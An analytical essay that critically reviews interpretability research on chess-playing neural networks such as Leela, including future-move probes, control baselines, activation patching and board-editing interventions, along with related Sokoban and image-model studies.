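As a small example, suppose U and V have two rows instead of 32, V turns the vector for g6 into (2, 1), and only three squares are possible.

| Square | U h_y | Score | Probability |
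|---|---|---|---|
| h4 | (1.5, 1) | 4 | 84.4% |
| e7 | (1, 0) | 2 | 11.4% |
| f7 | (0, 1) | 1 | 4.2% |

If the first move went to a different square, and V mapped that square's vector to (−1, 2), the scores would be 0.5, −1 and 2, and the probe would predict f7. The probe can therefore predict different third moves from the same board, depending on the first move.

The probe's design copies the calculation of an attention head in layer 12 that often links these two squares. Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of their 22,500 puzzles and tested it on the rest. Leela normally receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one. The researchers first fine-tuned it to play equally well without the previous positions, so the activations contain no record of earlier moves.

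The probe's accuracy mostly rises through the layers and peaks at 92% (±1 point) after layer 12. On an untrained copy of Leela, accuracy is 15% (±2 points). Picking one of the 64 squares at random would be right 1.6% of the time.

The 92% is the accuracy for the target square only, although the paper's abstract gives it as the accuracy for the move. A complete move also needs the right source square, so the accuracy for complete moves can't be higher and is probably a little lower. The 92% is also the best result among 15 layers on the test puzzles. Picking the best layer this way favours the probe, but it can't have added much, because the sampling error with 6,750 test puzzles is only about 0.3 points.

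### Three weights for every training puzzle

The target-square probe has 49,152 weights and was trained on 15,750 puzzles, or about three weights per puzzle. A probe of this size could probably memorise many of its training puzzles, although each is harder to memorise than a yes-or-no label because the correct square has to score higher than the other 63.

Memorising individual puzzles wouldn't produce 92% accuracy on new ones. The probe could more plausibly learn which third-move squares usually follow each first-move square, since a full table of these pairs has only 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, but this probably doesn't explain most of its accuracy. A probe on an untrained Leela could learn much of the same table, because the network's activations should still depend on each square's location, and it reached only 15%.

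A control task would measure this directly. The researcher would assign each first-move square a random third-move square and train the probe to predict it. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe learned random rules well, so a high control score wouldn't be surprising. Jenner and colleagues report that matrices with more or fewer than 32 rows work about equally well. If they tried much smaller matrices, the probe doesn't need most of its capacity.

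### How the puzzles were chosen

Jenner and colleagues selected the 22,500 puzzles from an initial 900,000 by filtering them with Leela and Little Demon 2, a chess network with 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 as many as Leela. Each network received every position along the principal variation separately.

| Rule for keeping a puzzle | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The small network gives each of the player's moves at most 10% | Remove puzzles with obvious moves |
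| Leela gives each of the player's moves at least 50% | Keep puzzles that Leela solves |
| The small network gives the opponent's reply at least 50% | Make the third move predictable in principle |

Jenner and colleagues explain the second rule by noting that when Leela fails a puzzle, it may represent any of many wrong continuations, so it is hard to know which one to look for. The rule is a sensible way to find out whether Leela ever represents a later move. But the 92% applies only to puzzles with one best line, an easily guessed reply and a third move that Leela finds once the position arises. It doesn't measure how often Leela represents a third move in ordinary positions, and Jenner and colleagues say they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

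The filtering rules also changed the kind of puzzle in the dataset. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering. In most of these, the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. A probe for the reply's target square could therefore be right 83% of the time by repeating the first move's target square, t₁.

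That shortcut doesn't give the third move, but sacrifices may still make it easier to guess. After a sacrifice and a capture, the player has lost one piece and an opposing piece has moved to t₁. The rest of the board is usually unchanged, so most of what decides the third move is already visible in the starting position.

Jenner and colleagues analysed the two groups of puzzles separately and found weaker results where the first two target squares differ. The overall accuracy still sets a limit on how much weaker the probe can be there. If the test puzzles have the same mix and the probe is right on every puzzle where the squares coincide, it must be right on a share b of the others such that

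0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × b = 0.92

This gives b = 53%. The probe's success can't come only from sacrifices, because even in this worst case it would find more than half of the third moves in the other puzzles.

### Could the probe guess the third move?

The probe needs t₁ as an input, which is legitimate because Leela has chosen its first move by the end of the network. The untrained network is a weak comparison, though. Its probe also receives t₁ but must read the board through 15 layers of random weights, so its 15% accuracy may reflect how badly those layers preserve the board rather than how hard the third move is to guess.

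Jenner and colleagues infer from the 15% that the probe can't be "doing all the work". That is sound for a probe that reads random activations, but it doesn't show how well a probe could do with Leela's activations if they contained only the first move and well-organised facts about the current board, such as which squares each piece attacks.

The paper's best evidence against this worry comes from the small network. According to the paper, this network gives the third move a probability of at most 10%, even when it sees the position after the reply. Without help from Leela's calculations, a probe would therefore have to guess from the original board a move that the small network doesn't favour even when given the later position.

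The small network is still an imperfect substitute for a probe that guesses. It learned to play whole games, while the probe trains on 15,750 positions that all contain a winning line. Such a probe can learn patterns common in puzzles, for instance that the third move often gives check, that would be unreliable in most positions.

There is also some doubt about which moves the filter covered. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reused the dataset but describes different rules, under which the small network gives less than 5% probability to the first move and more than 70% to the reply, with no limit on the third move. If so, some third moves could be obvious once the reply is on the board, which would weaken the answer considerably. Jenner and colleagues released the small network and the unfiltered puzzles, so anyone can check how hard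 the third moves are.

A researcher could use the same files to build a better baseline by training the bilinear probe on the small network's activations, with the same puzzles and the same t₁. If that probe also predicted the third move well, its accuracy would be weak evidence of look-ahead, because the small network doesn't even find the first move. The only probing baseline in the released code is the untrained copy of Leela.

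### Fifth and seventh moves

Cruz extended the method to longer lines, with the same version of Leela. Cruz took the puzzles of up to five moves from the existing dataset and added 2,200 puzzles of exactly seven moves. The seventh move comes six moves after the one Leela is choosing, with three replies by the opponent in between.

Cruz classifies puzzles by numbering their target squares in order of appearance. The knight sacrifice on g6 is a 112 puzzle, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. A puzzle whose three moves land on three different squares is a 123.

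In puzzles of type 1123456, the probe is less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh move it is only slightly more accurate than a probe on an untrained network. In puzzles of type 12345, the probe predicts both sides' moves with high accuracy, and its accuracy is generally highest at layer 13. The fourth move, by the opponent, is harder to predict than the fifth, by the player.

All the labels for 1123456 puzzles come from the same positions, so a lack of training data can't explain why accuracy falls with distance. Too little data could help explain why the seventh move scores so low, though. If Cruz used 70% of the seven-move puzzles for training, the probe had at most 1,540 training puzzles, and with 32-row matrices it would have about 32 weights per puzzle.

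The labels also become less certain with distance. For the seven-move puzzles, Cruz dropped the rule about the opponent's reply and required Leela to find only the first three moves. Suppose each listed reply is the expected one 80% of the time, and any other reply would change the moves that follow. The fifth move depends on two replies and the seventh on three, so even with perfect foresight, Leela would predict the listed fifth move only 64% of the time and the listed seventh move 51% of the time. Some of the decline may come from lines that weren't fully predictable rather than from a limit on how far ahead Leela looks.

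Uncertainty about the opponent's reply may also explain why the fourth move is harder to read out than the fifth. The puzzle database guarantees a single winning move only for the player, and the same fifth move can win after several different replies. Cruz suggests instead that Leela represents the opponent's moves less directly than its own.

The probe on the untrained network also does notably better on the first and second moves than on later ones. Cruz attributes this to possible biases or common patterns in chess openings. A simpler explanation is that the pieces on the current board restrict the next two moves more than the moves after them. Under either explanation, the untrained baseline contains some information about the position that a probe can use to guess moves, and a clearer description of the board would probably contain more.

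### Results differ by type of puzzle

The probe's accuracy is averaged over puzzles that Leela seems to process differently. Cruz measured this by replacing the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered board, then recording how much less Leela favoured the correct first move. In five-move puzzles, the effect of replacing the activations on the fifth move's target square depends on the pattern of the last three moves.

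| Last three target squares | What happens | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent moves to the square where the player just landed, and the player then moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | The player moves to the square where the opponent just landed | 11233 | Weak |

The same order holds for the third move in three-move puzzles and, less clearly, for the seventh move in longer ones. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela processes the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways. Results also differ depending on whether the line ends in checkmate.

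The effect is strongest for the sacrifice pattern, which the filtering made so common. An accuracy averaged over the 22,500 puzzles therefore gives most weight to the cases with the strongest evidence of look-ahead. Reporting the third-move probe's accuracy separately for 112, 123 and 122 puzzles would be more informative than one average, especially with the first-move baseline beside each.

In puzzles labelled 111, all three moves land on the same square, so repeating t₁ gives the right answer for the third move. The dataset contains enough of these puzzles for Cruz to analyse them, and a fair test should either exclude them or count how many correct answers come from them.

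### Does Leela follow two lines at once?

The third-move probe tests for one line in each puzzle. Cruz looked for signs of a second line in positions where Leela's probability is split between two first moves. Cruz searched about four million puzzles and found 609 in which Leela gives each of two first moves at least 30% and, after each of them, gives at least 70% to one reply and at least 70% to one third move. The first and third moves of the two lines, A and B, go to four different squares. Cruz excluded puzzles in which the correct line ends in checkmate.

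Changing the activations on the target square of B's first move makes Leela more likely to play A, as expected, because the policy head uses those activations to score that move. Changing the activations on the target square of B's third move also often makes Leela more likely to play A, and the same happens with A and B swapped.

Part of this follows from the softmax, which divides each move's weight by the total. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45% and all other moves share 10%. If the change halves B's weight before that division, A rises to 0.45 / 0.775 = 58%, although its own score hasn't changed. A's rise therefore doesn't show that Leela compares the two lines.

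The square of B's third move affects Leela's choice. If Leela represented only line A, that square, which matters two moves later in line B, should have little influence. The result suggests that Leela holds information about both continuations on separate squares, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that BT4 processes candidate moves largely in parallel.

The evidence is thin, however. Cruz reports results for four types of puzzle, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 examples. In about half to two thirds of the puzzles, Leela also assigns clearly unequal probabilities to the two first moves. The effects are smaller than in puzzles with one line, and they vary by type.

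The bilinear probe could test for a second line more directly, because its prediction depends on t₁. A researcher could run it twice on the same activations, first with the target square of A's first move and then with that of B's. If it predicted A's third move and then B's, the activations would contain both continuations in a form that one probe can read. If it predicted A's third move both times, the probe would be finding the most important square on the board regardless of the first move. The 609 puzzles would suit this test well.

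### An image model with stronger controls

The future-move probes with the most complete controls come from a network that was not built for chess. Razlighi and colleagues fine-tuned an image-editing model to mark the best move on a picture of the board, with the source square in blue and the target square in red. The model was trained only to produce the next move. They then tested whether its activations also predict the opponent's reply and the player's third move.

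The model divides its input into small patches, four to each chess square, and the researchers averaged the four patch vectors into one vector of 4,096 numbers per square. The same logistic regression is applied to every square's vector to estimate the probability that the square is part of the move in question. It has 4,096 weights and a constant, compared with 49,152 weights in the Leela probe. Each of the 20,000 training puzzles supplies up to 64 training examples, one per square.

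For every position, the probe ranks the squares from most to least likely. The ranking's score is its average precision. Each correct square gets a fraction, which is the number of correct squares found up to and including it divided by its rank, and the score is the mean of these fractions. If a move's two squares come first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 75%.

Before scoring a reply, the researchers removed the squares of the first move from both the ranking and the label. For the third move, they removed the squares of both earlier moves. Otherwise, a probe could find the square the model is about to move to and be scored as correct whenever the opponent captures there. In the g6 puzzle, this leaves only the starting square of Black's pawn as the correct answer for the reply.

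The model's activations were compared with four baselines. The first describes the whole board as seen from each square. The second adds the true first move to that description. The third uses activations from the same image model before fine-tuning, and the fourth pairs the fine-tuned model's activations with labels from a different position.

| Input to the probe | Reply | Third move |
|---|---|---|
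| Chance | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Board | 32.1% | 38.0% |
| Board and true first move | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| Model before fine-tuning | 39.2% | 39.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 47.8% | 47.1% |

The fine-tuned model beats the best baseline by 7.0 points on the reply (95% interval 6.0 to 7.9) and 5.7 points on the third move (4.7 to 6.7), so chance is unlikely to explain the gains. The researchers used separate puzzles to choose the layer, the noise level and the penalty, then evaluated each chosen probe only once on the 3,679 test puzzles.

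The baselines account for most of the probe's score. A baseline that uses only the board reaches 38.0% on the third move, about four fifths of what the probe gets from the fine-tuned model. If a perfect score were possible, the model's activations would close only about a tenth of the gap between the best baseline and 100%. If the probe were compared only with chance, its score would look like overwhelming evidence that the model represents the third move.

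Adding the true first move improves guesses of the reply by 8.8 points and of the third move by only 3.4. So for these puzzles, most of what can be guessed about the third move comes from the board itself. If Leela's puzzles are similar, its untrained baseline most clearly lacks a readable board.

Labels from another position show how well a probe can do by learning only where such moves usually land. Razlighi and colleagues report that the model's activations beat this baseline too, but they give no separate figure for it.

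The strongest baseline is linear, so it can't fully compute the board after the first move. The fine-tuned model might represent that board, or facts about it, without representing any later move, and this could account for some of the six or seven points.

The model generates its picture by removing noise in steps, and the probe can already read both moves at the first step. For the reply, the score is 47.8% at full noise and 46.9% ten steps later. This is evidence that the probe doesn't only read the finished picture. The probe reads both moves best in block 16 of 32, halfway through the network.

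These percentages aren't comparable with Leela's 92%. They are average precision over source and target squares, while Leela's figure is the accuracy of a single best guess among 64 squares. The puzzles also differ. Razlighi and colleagues don't mention keeping only the puzzles that the model solves, and image models trained on the same million puzzles predict the correct first move in fewer than half of the test positions. The labels always follow the correct solution, so in many cases the probe has to predict what comes after a move that the model wouldn't play.

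### What happens after a wrong first move?

A second model by Razlighi and colleagues generates video of the continuation it predicts, drawing its move, the resulting board, the opponent's reply and so on. When its first move is correct, the reply it draws matches the puzzle 40.9% of the time. When both are correct, the third move matches 39.5% of the time.

When the model's first move is wrong, the imagined reply tends to be one that lets the mistake succeed. According to Stockfish, the imagined reply is the opponent's best one in 51.4% of puzzles after a correct first move, but in only 28.6% after a wrong one. Compared with the best reply, it overstates the model's chance of winning by 3.8 percentage points after correct moves and by 35.9 points after wrong ones.

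This supports Jenner and colleagues' reason for leaving out failed puzzles. If Leela behaves similarly, a probe trained to find the correct line would miss the line Leela predicts on those puzzles. It also suggests that solved puzzles make look-ahead appear more accurate than it is, because on failed puzzles Leela may represent continuations that are just as detailed but wrong.

### Plans in Sokoban

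Researchers don't need to select solved puzzles if they label what a network later does instead of what it should do. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. Their network has no built-in simulator of the game. It keeps 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers and updates them three times before every action.

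They let the network play, then labelled each square with the direction from which the player next steps onto it, or "never". They also labelled each square with the direction in which the next box leaves it. A linear probe that reads one square has 32 × 5 = 160 weights. Since most squares are labelled "never", they took the unweighted mean of the five classes' F1 scores.

Probes on the network's activations did far better than the same probes on the raw board. Also giving the probes the eight neighbouring squares helped considerably on the raw board but hardly at all on the activations, which suggests that the network has already gathered the relevant information into each square's activations. However, the raw-board probes get at most nine squares as input, so they don't show how well the route could be predicted from the whole board. The Leela study has the same limitation.

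Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates. The probes' predictions of the network's later actions improved over these updates. The board didn't change, so the improvement must come from the network's further processing and not from new clues in the input.

They also used the probes' weights to change the plan. In levels built with a short and a long route, they added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route and the direction for the right turn to the start of the long one. At the last layer, this made the player take the long route in 98.8% of levels and push a box along it in 80.6%. Adding random directions of similar size did this in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

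The same kind of label would work in chess. Leela could play both sides from any position, and its own third move would be the label, good or not. That would extend the test to failed puzzles and ordinary positions, and a first-move baseline there would measure how much of each continuation a probe could guess.

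## Does the network use what the probe reads?

Control tasks and baselines can't show whether a network uses the information that a probe finds, because they never involve the layers after the probe. Suppose an activation vector contains a number a, which is +1 when White has a knight on f3 and −1 otherwise, and another number b. A later layer scores some move as

score = w × a + b

A probe reads *a* perfectly whether *w* is 5 or 0, and every control gives the same result in both cases because none depends on *w*. To learn whether *w* is zero, a researcher has to change *a* and see whether the score changes.

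Interventions of this kind show that the board representation in the middle layers of move-list networks affects their moves, and that Leela's representation of the squares of later moves affects its choices. The main evidence that a network doesn't use what the probe reads comes from the last layer of move-list networks, where few remaining steps could use the board.

### Removing a piece from the network's board

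Karvonen tested the two move-list networks on 5,000 positions by deleting a piece that the network was about to move. In one position, the network is about to move a white pawn from c2 to c3. The probe for c2 has a set of weights for "my pawn", which is a direction in activation space, and Karvonen subtracts it from the residual stream:

x′ = x − αp

Here x is the activation vector, p is the probe's direction scaled to length one, and α sets the strength of the edit. The game text stays the same, so it still implies a pawn on c2. If the network chooses its moves using the board the probe reads, the new moves should be legal on a board without that pawn. Karvonen edited four layers of the smaller network and five of the larger one, then sampled five moves for each position.

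| Network | Edit | Legal on the original board | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | None | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | Piece removed | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | None | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | Piece removed | 81.8% | 90.4% |

Without the edit, most moves are illegal on the altered board because the network keeps moving the piece that is no longer there.

In some positions, the edit makes the network treat the pawn's square as empty. The last column alone can't show this, because most moves would also be legal on the altered board if the edit only stopped the network from moving that pawn, so both columns are needed. With the edit, 92.0% of the larger network's moves are legal on the altered board and 85.4% on the original one. At least 6.6% of its moves are therefore legal only when the pawn is gone, such as a queen move from d3 to c2. For the smaller network,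 the figure is at least 8.6%. Without the edit, this share is at most 0.2%, because almost every move is legal on the original board.

Karvonen's edit to remove the pawn on c2 also made the probes locate the other pawns less clearly. Some interference is unavoidable because the 64 probes have 832 directions in total, which can't all be at right angles in a 512-dimensional activation space. Choosing the best edit strength α for each position raised the share of legal moves to about 98%, but this is an upper bound because Karvonen chose α by checking which value worked.

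Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer network:

| Layer edited | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

In the first two layers, the edit does worse than no edit, so it seems to damage the network's processing. It works best in the middle layers. At the last layer, the result is about the same as the 41.0% without an edit. Only the output stage follows that layer, and it turns the activations directly into a score for each character, so no later layer can work out which moves the missing pawn would allow.

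### Controls for the edits

Davis and colleagues ran a similar experiment with more controls on their 12-layer network, which outputs a move as a starting square and an ending square. They trained separate probes for each phase of a move, then subtracted the direction for the piece the network was about to move. They scored each edit by how much of the network's probability went to legal choices.

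| Edit | Board used to judge legality | Probability on legal choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 99.7% |
| None | Piece removed | 41.0% |
| Linear probe | Piece removed | 88.8% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Piece removed | about 41% |
| Activations from six tokens later | The board six tokens later | 62.0% |

When the probe's edit was replaced with a random vector of the same length, the network's top choice stayed the same in 98.75% of cases, compared with only 0.05% for the probe's direction. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the edit, not just its size.

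The autoencoder edits left the network's behaviour almost unchanged. The paper's abstract reports a 41% success rate for them, but the network scores 41.0% with no edit. The slight improvement is statistically significant because there were about 400,000 edits, and Davis and colleagues call it too small to matter.

The 88.8% for linear probes is harder to interpret than Karvonen's result. On average, the network assigns about 60% of the probability to its most likely starting square. An edit that only suppressed that square, and kept the others in the same proportions, would bring the legal share close to 100% without changing anything else about the board.

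One example from Davis and colleagues rules this out. After White moves a pawn to e4 and Black replies with a pawn to d5, the network gives a probability of 75.8% to capturing that pawn. They subtracted the directions for black pawns on d5 and e7 and added those for black pawns on d7 and e5. On the altered board, White's pawn on e4 has nothing to capture, and the pawn on e5 blocks it. The network's probability for moving it became negligible, and a move by the pawn on d2 received 76%. The edit didn't change e4, so the network must have combined the new contents of other squares with the rule for how pawns move. This is a single example, but the same test would be easy to run on thousands of positions.

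They also asked whether the same edit should work for a position however the game reached it. They found that different move orders leading to the same position give similar activations, which makes this plausible but doesn't guarantee it. A direct test would apply the same edit after several move orders and compare the results.

### Making a network play better

Karvonen also used the skill probe's direction to change how well the networks play. For comparison, Karvonen made a second "skill vector" by averaging the activations from 2,000 games between strong players and subtracting the average from 2,000 games between weak players. Adding or subtracting this second vector changed the networks' scores against the weakest setting of Stockfish, over 5,000 games each.

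| Network and starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Weaker play is poor evidence that the direction represents skill, because almost any damage to a network makes it play worse. This is true even though Karvonen kept at least 98% of the network's moves legal. Stronger play is better evidence, because damage would rarely cause it. The improvement is largest after random moves, which fits Karvonen's explanation that the network responds to those moves, which resemble weak play, by playing like a weak player. After random moves, the probe's own direction did almost as well for the larger network, raising its score to 42.2%, but the smaller network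 reached only 24.7%.

### Swapping activations in Leela

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to test whether Leela's activations on the squares of later moves affect its choice of move. They replaced the activations on one square, at one layer, with those from a slightly altered copy of the puzzle, and measured how much less likely the winning move became. Cruz later applied the same method to longer lines.

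Each altered copy has a pawn added, a pawn removed or another piece moved. Jenner and colleagues kept only changes that reduced Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the move's score in the small network. They aimed to select changes whose importance a simple rule of thumb would miss.

Effects are in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. At layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's target square lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's target and the altered square, the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle averages only 0.55. The altered square has the largest effect in the early layers, the third move's target in the middle layers and the first move's target in the final layers.

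The policy head scores a move from the move's start and target squares, so information about the third move's target must reach the first move's squares to affect the choice. The attention head in layer 12 that Jenner and colleagues copied for their probe seems to carry this information. The head has one weight for each pair of squares, 4,096 in all. The weight that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target is the largest in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting this weight to zero lowers the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together has a much smaller effect.

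Another experiment suggests that h4 matters in the example puzzle because Leela is working out what a rook would do there, rather than because of a fact about the current board, such as Black having no piece that defends h4. Leela has attention heads that connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that will make the third move and cut the connections out of that move's target square. In the example, this would cut what rook heads carry from h4, although no rook stands there yet. They left the connection to the rook's present square intact so that the network could still find the move itself. In puzzles with more than three moves, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Cutting the same connections in heads for other pieces, or connections from a random square, had little effect. A fact about the current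 board alone makes it hard to explain why the heads for that particular piece matter.

In the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, the result reverses, and zeroing the other 4,095 attention weights does more harm than zeroing the single one. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may have a different function in those puzzles.

Patching also replaces all 768 numbers on a square, not only the part that the future-move probe reads. Patching shows that the square affects the choice of move, and the probe shows that the third move can be decoded from the square, but no single experiment connects the two. An experiment could connect them by changing the activations until the probe predicted a different third move, then checking whether Leela's first move changed to match. Bush and colleagues' edits to the planned route in Sokoban come closer to doing this.

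Information that a probe can read may affect the network's output without determining it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated the Leela experiments on 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, where an earlier layer finds the solution but the final output is wrong. A probe could still decode the third move, and that move's target square still had an unusually large effect on the winning move's probability, though a smaller one than in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still had the right answer after the last attention module, so only the final MLP could have overturned it.

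### Attacking the board that the probe reads

Balogh and Jelasity reached a more sceptical conclusion from 24 move-list networks, using six sets of games and four training objectives. One objective was to predict the next token, and another was to spread probability evenly over all legal continuations. The other two added a board probe trained together with the network.

They let an opponent play White against each network, using only legal moves, and counted a success when the network replied with an illegal move or wrongly ended the game. One opponent chose the move that made the board probe's loss as large as possible. If the network relied on the board that the probe reads, they reasoned, misleading the probe should also mislead the network. Another opponent looked for the move most likely to bring about an illegal reply, and a third played at random. These are the success rates against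 three of the networks trained to predict the next token:

| Training games | Random moves | Moves that mislead the probe | Moves that invite an illegal reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 54.1% | 97.2% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 10.7% | about 6% | about 39% |

The attack on the probe therefore rarely succeeds against some networks, but succeeds more often against others. Its weakness is clearer against the 12 networks trained on random games, where random play did better every time. Balogh and Jelasity checked that the attack did make the probe less accurate, so something else must explain why it didn't cause more illegal moves.

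They attribute this to a weak causal link between the board and the move. But the attack changes the input position rather than editing the network's activations directly, so it can only compare the probe's mistakes with the network's. The probe's loss adds up errors on all 64 squares, most of which may not matter for the next move. Even if the probe and the network both misplace a rook in the corner, the network can still make a legal knight move. The probe may also fail in unusual positions where the network's own record of the board is still correct.

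Balogh and Jelasity then checked whether the illegal moves that this attack caused were legal on the board read by the probe. The caption of their table describes the numbers as the share of these moves that are *legal* on the probe's board, but the text describes them as the share that are *illegal* on it. For the Lichess network trained on the next token, the number is 19.3%. If the caption is right, about four fifths of the illegal moves were also illegal on the probe's board, so following that board could not explain them. If the text is right, about four fifths were legal on that board, which would be evidence that the network follows it.

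The caption is almost certainly right. It is the only reading that supports the paper's conclusion, and it also fits the result for a network with a jointly trained probe. On ordinary Lichess games, that probe gets practically every square right, so an illegal move should nearly always be illegal on the probe's board too. The table's figure for this network is 2.3%, which is plausible as the share of illegal moves that are legal on the probe's board but very implausible as the share that are illegal there.

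Even so, the result doesn't show that the network ignores the board. A player who sees every piece correctly can still overlook a check or try to castle when it isn't allowed. In Balogh and Jelasity's breakdown of the errors, the most common kinds include moving a piece that can't move and breaking a special rule, such as jumping over another piece. Moves from an empty square, which would point more directly to the network having the board wrong, are not the main kind of error.

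### What do nearly orthogonal gradients mean?

Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients at the last layer, one for the probe's loss and one for the next-token loss. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would increase that loss fastest. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The average over each network's examples was between 0 and 0.034. They conclude that the board and the next move depend on independent parts of the activations.

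In 768 dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. The cosine between two random vectors has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

1 / √768 = 0.036

An angle close to 90° is typical of unrelated vectors and isn't a sign of special separation. The averages are still informative because random cosines cancel out over many examples. Over 10,000 independent pairs, the average cosine would vary by only about 0.0004. The Lichess network's average of 0.034 is far above that, so its two gradients tend to agree slightly but consistently. In three of the networks trained on all legal continuations with a joint probe, the average is zero to three decimal places.

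An average cosine of zero between the two gradients wouldn't prove that the tasks are independent either. Suppose the probe and the output stage both use the same single number. In one position, changing that number to correct the probe's reading of the board makes the move that was played more likely, so the gradients agree and the cosine is 1. In another, it makes the played move less likely, and the cosine is −1. The average is zero even though both tasks rely entirely on the same number. The probe's gradient also comes mainly from squares where the probe is wrong or unsure, so it provides little information about the squares the probe reads correctly.

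The angle between two probes' directions can mislead, as Chawla and colleagues found in Othello. They trained networks on two versions of the game and fitted a board probe for each version. For one pair of versions, the two probes' directions were only moderately similar, yet adding the first version's directions changed the network's representation of the board in the second version almost as well as adding the second version's own directions.

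### The last layer is a poor place to look

All of Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer. In Karvonen's single-layer edits, removing a piece has a large effect in the middle of the network and almost none at the last layer, so a network can use the board to choose its move even if the two are not linked at the last layer. If the 24 networks that Balogh and Jelasity probed work the same way, the board has already affected the move before the probe reads it.

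This also weakens the argument from joint training. Adding a board probe to the training barely reduced illegal moves, which Balogh and Jelasity count as evidence that the network doesn't use the board. But that probe only requires the last layer to contain the board, and information that first appears there comes too late to help the network choose a move.

Balogh and Jelasity found that many of their networks also broke down after 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. They suggest that a network with a proper record of the board wouldn't depend on the length of the game. But training never adjusts a GPT-2-style network's position vectors for moves beyond the longest game, so any such network could fail there, whether or not it uses the board. Some LLaMA networks, which have a different design, could still make legal moves past that point.

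In the study's strongest result, starting games with 60 random moves, which produce unfamiliar positions, raised the success rate of the opponent that invites illegal replies from about 39% to 86% against the Lichess network. This network clearly hasn't learned the rules and the board well enough to handle every position. But an inaccurate internal board can still influence its moves, and the illegal moves might come from using it.

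Applying Karvonen's edits to each layer of these networks would test the disagreement directly. If removing a piece from the middle layers did not change the network's moves, the sceptical conclusion would be much more convincing. Balogh and Jelasity have released their networks, so the experiment is feasible.

### Information that the output layer leaves unused

In Maia-2, which imitates players of different ratings, probes detect chess concepts about equally well at every rating, although the network blunders far more at low ratings. *Playing Dumb* tests whether the low-rating activations also contain enough information to find the best move. The researchers froze everything except the policy head, which has 8.2% of the parameters, and retrained it to choose the best move. They did this separately for 71 concepts, using positions where the original network blunders at the lowest rating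 but finds the best move at a higher rating.

| Policy head | Best moves, ratings below 1200 | Best moves, ratings 1800 to 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% | 89.4% |
| Retrained | 82.8% | 91.2% |

A linear policy head can't do much calculation of its own, so the low-rating activations must contain information that could lead to better moves but that the original head doesn't use to choose them. Heads trained only on activations from the highest rating did nearly as well, choosing the best move 80.0% of the time at the lowest ratings. The new head therefore didn't need to train on low-rating activations to correct for their peculiarities.

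However, the retrained head is itself a linear probe with the best move as its label, so it needs the same kind of controls. Each head trains on positions that share a concept, such as a threat to the player's piece on e4. In those positions, the best move often moves or defends that piece. A head could learn to favour such moves without finding the threat in the activations, because the choice of positions guarantees the threat. This would also explain why heads trained on one concept did worse than the original on positions with other concepts, except at the lowest ratings. The paper presents that result as evidence of specialised knowledge. Training a single head on all the concepts together, and comparing it with a guess based on the most common best moves for each concept, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

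In a second experiment, the researchers left the original head unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder to find and strengthen features associated with each concept. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random features. The concept probes' average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The original head can therefore respond to this information when the signal is strong enough, which supports the view that the network has more relevant information at low ratings than its moves suggest.

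The original head is the same at every rating, so the change that causes the blunders happens before the head. Retraining the head shows that a researcher can correct the moves there, but these experiments don't locate the cause of the weaker play.

### Why deleting one direction doesn't test necessity

It might seem natural to test use by deleting the direction that a probe reads. If w is that direction, scaled to length one, the deletion is

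h′ = h − (h·w)w

Jiang shows that the information a probe reads usually survives an attempt to delete it from the network. A drop in performance after the deletion, or the lack of one, therefore doesn't establish whether the network needed that information.

Suppose the activations store the same fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second number. If the network's later layers use the first number, performance collapses even though y is still in the activations. If they use the second, performance doesn't change even though the network depends completely on y.

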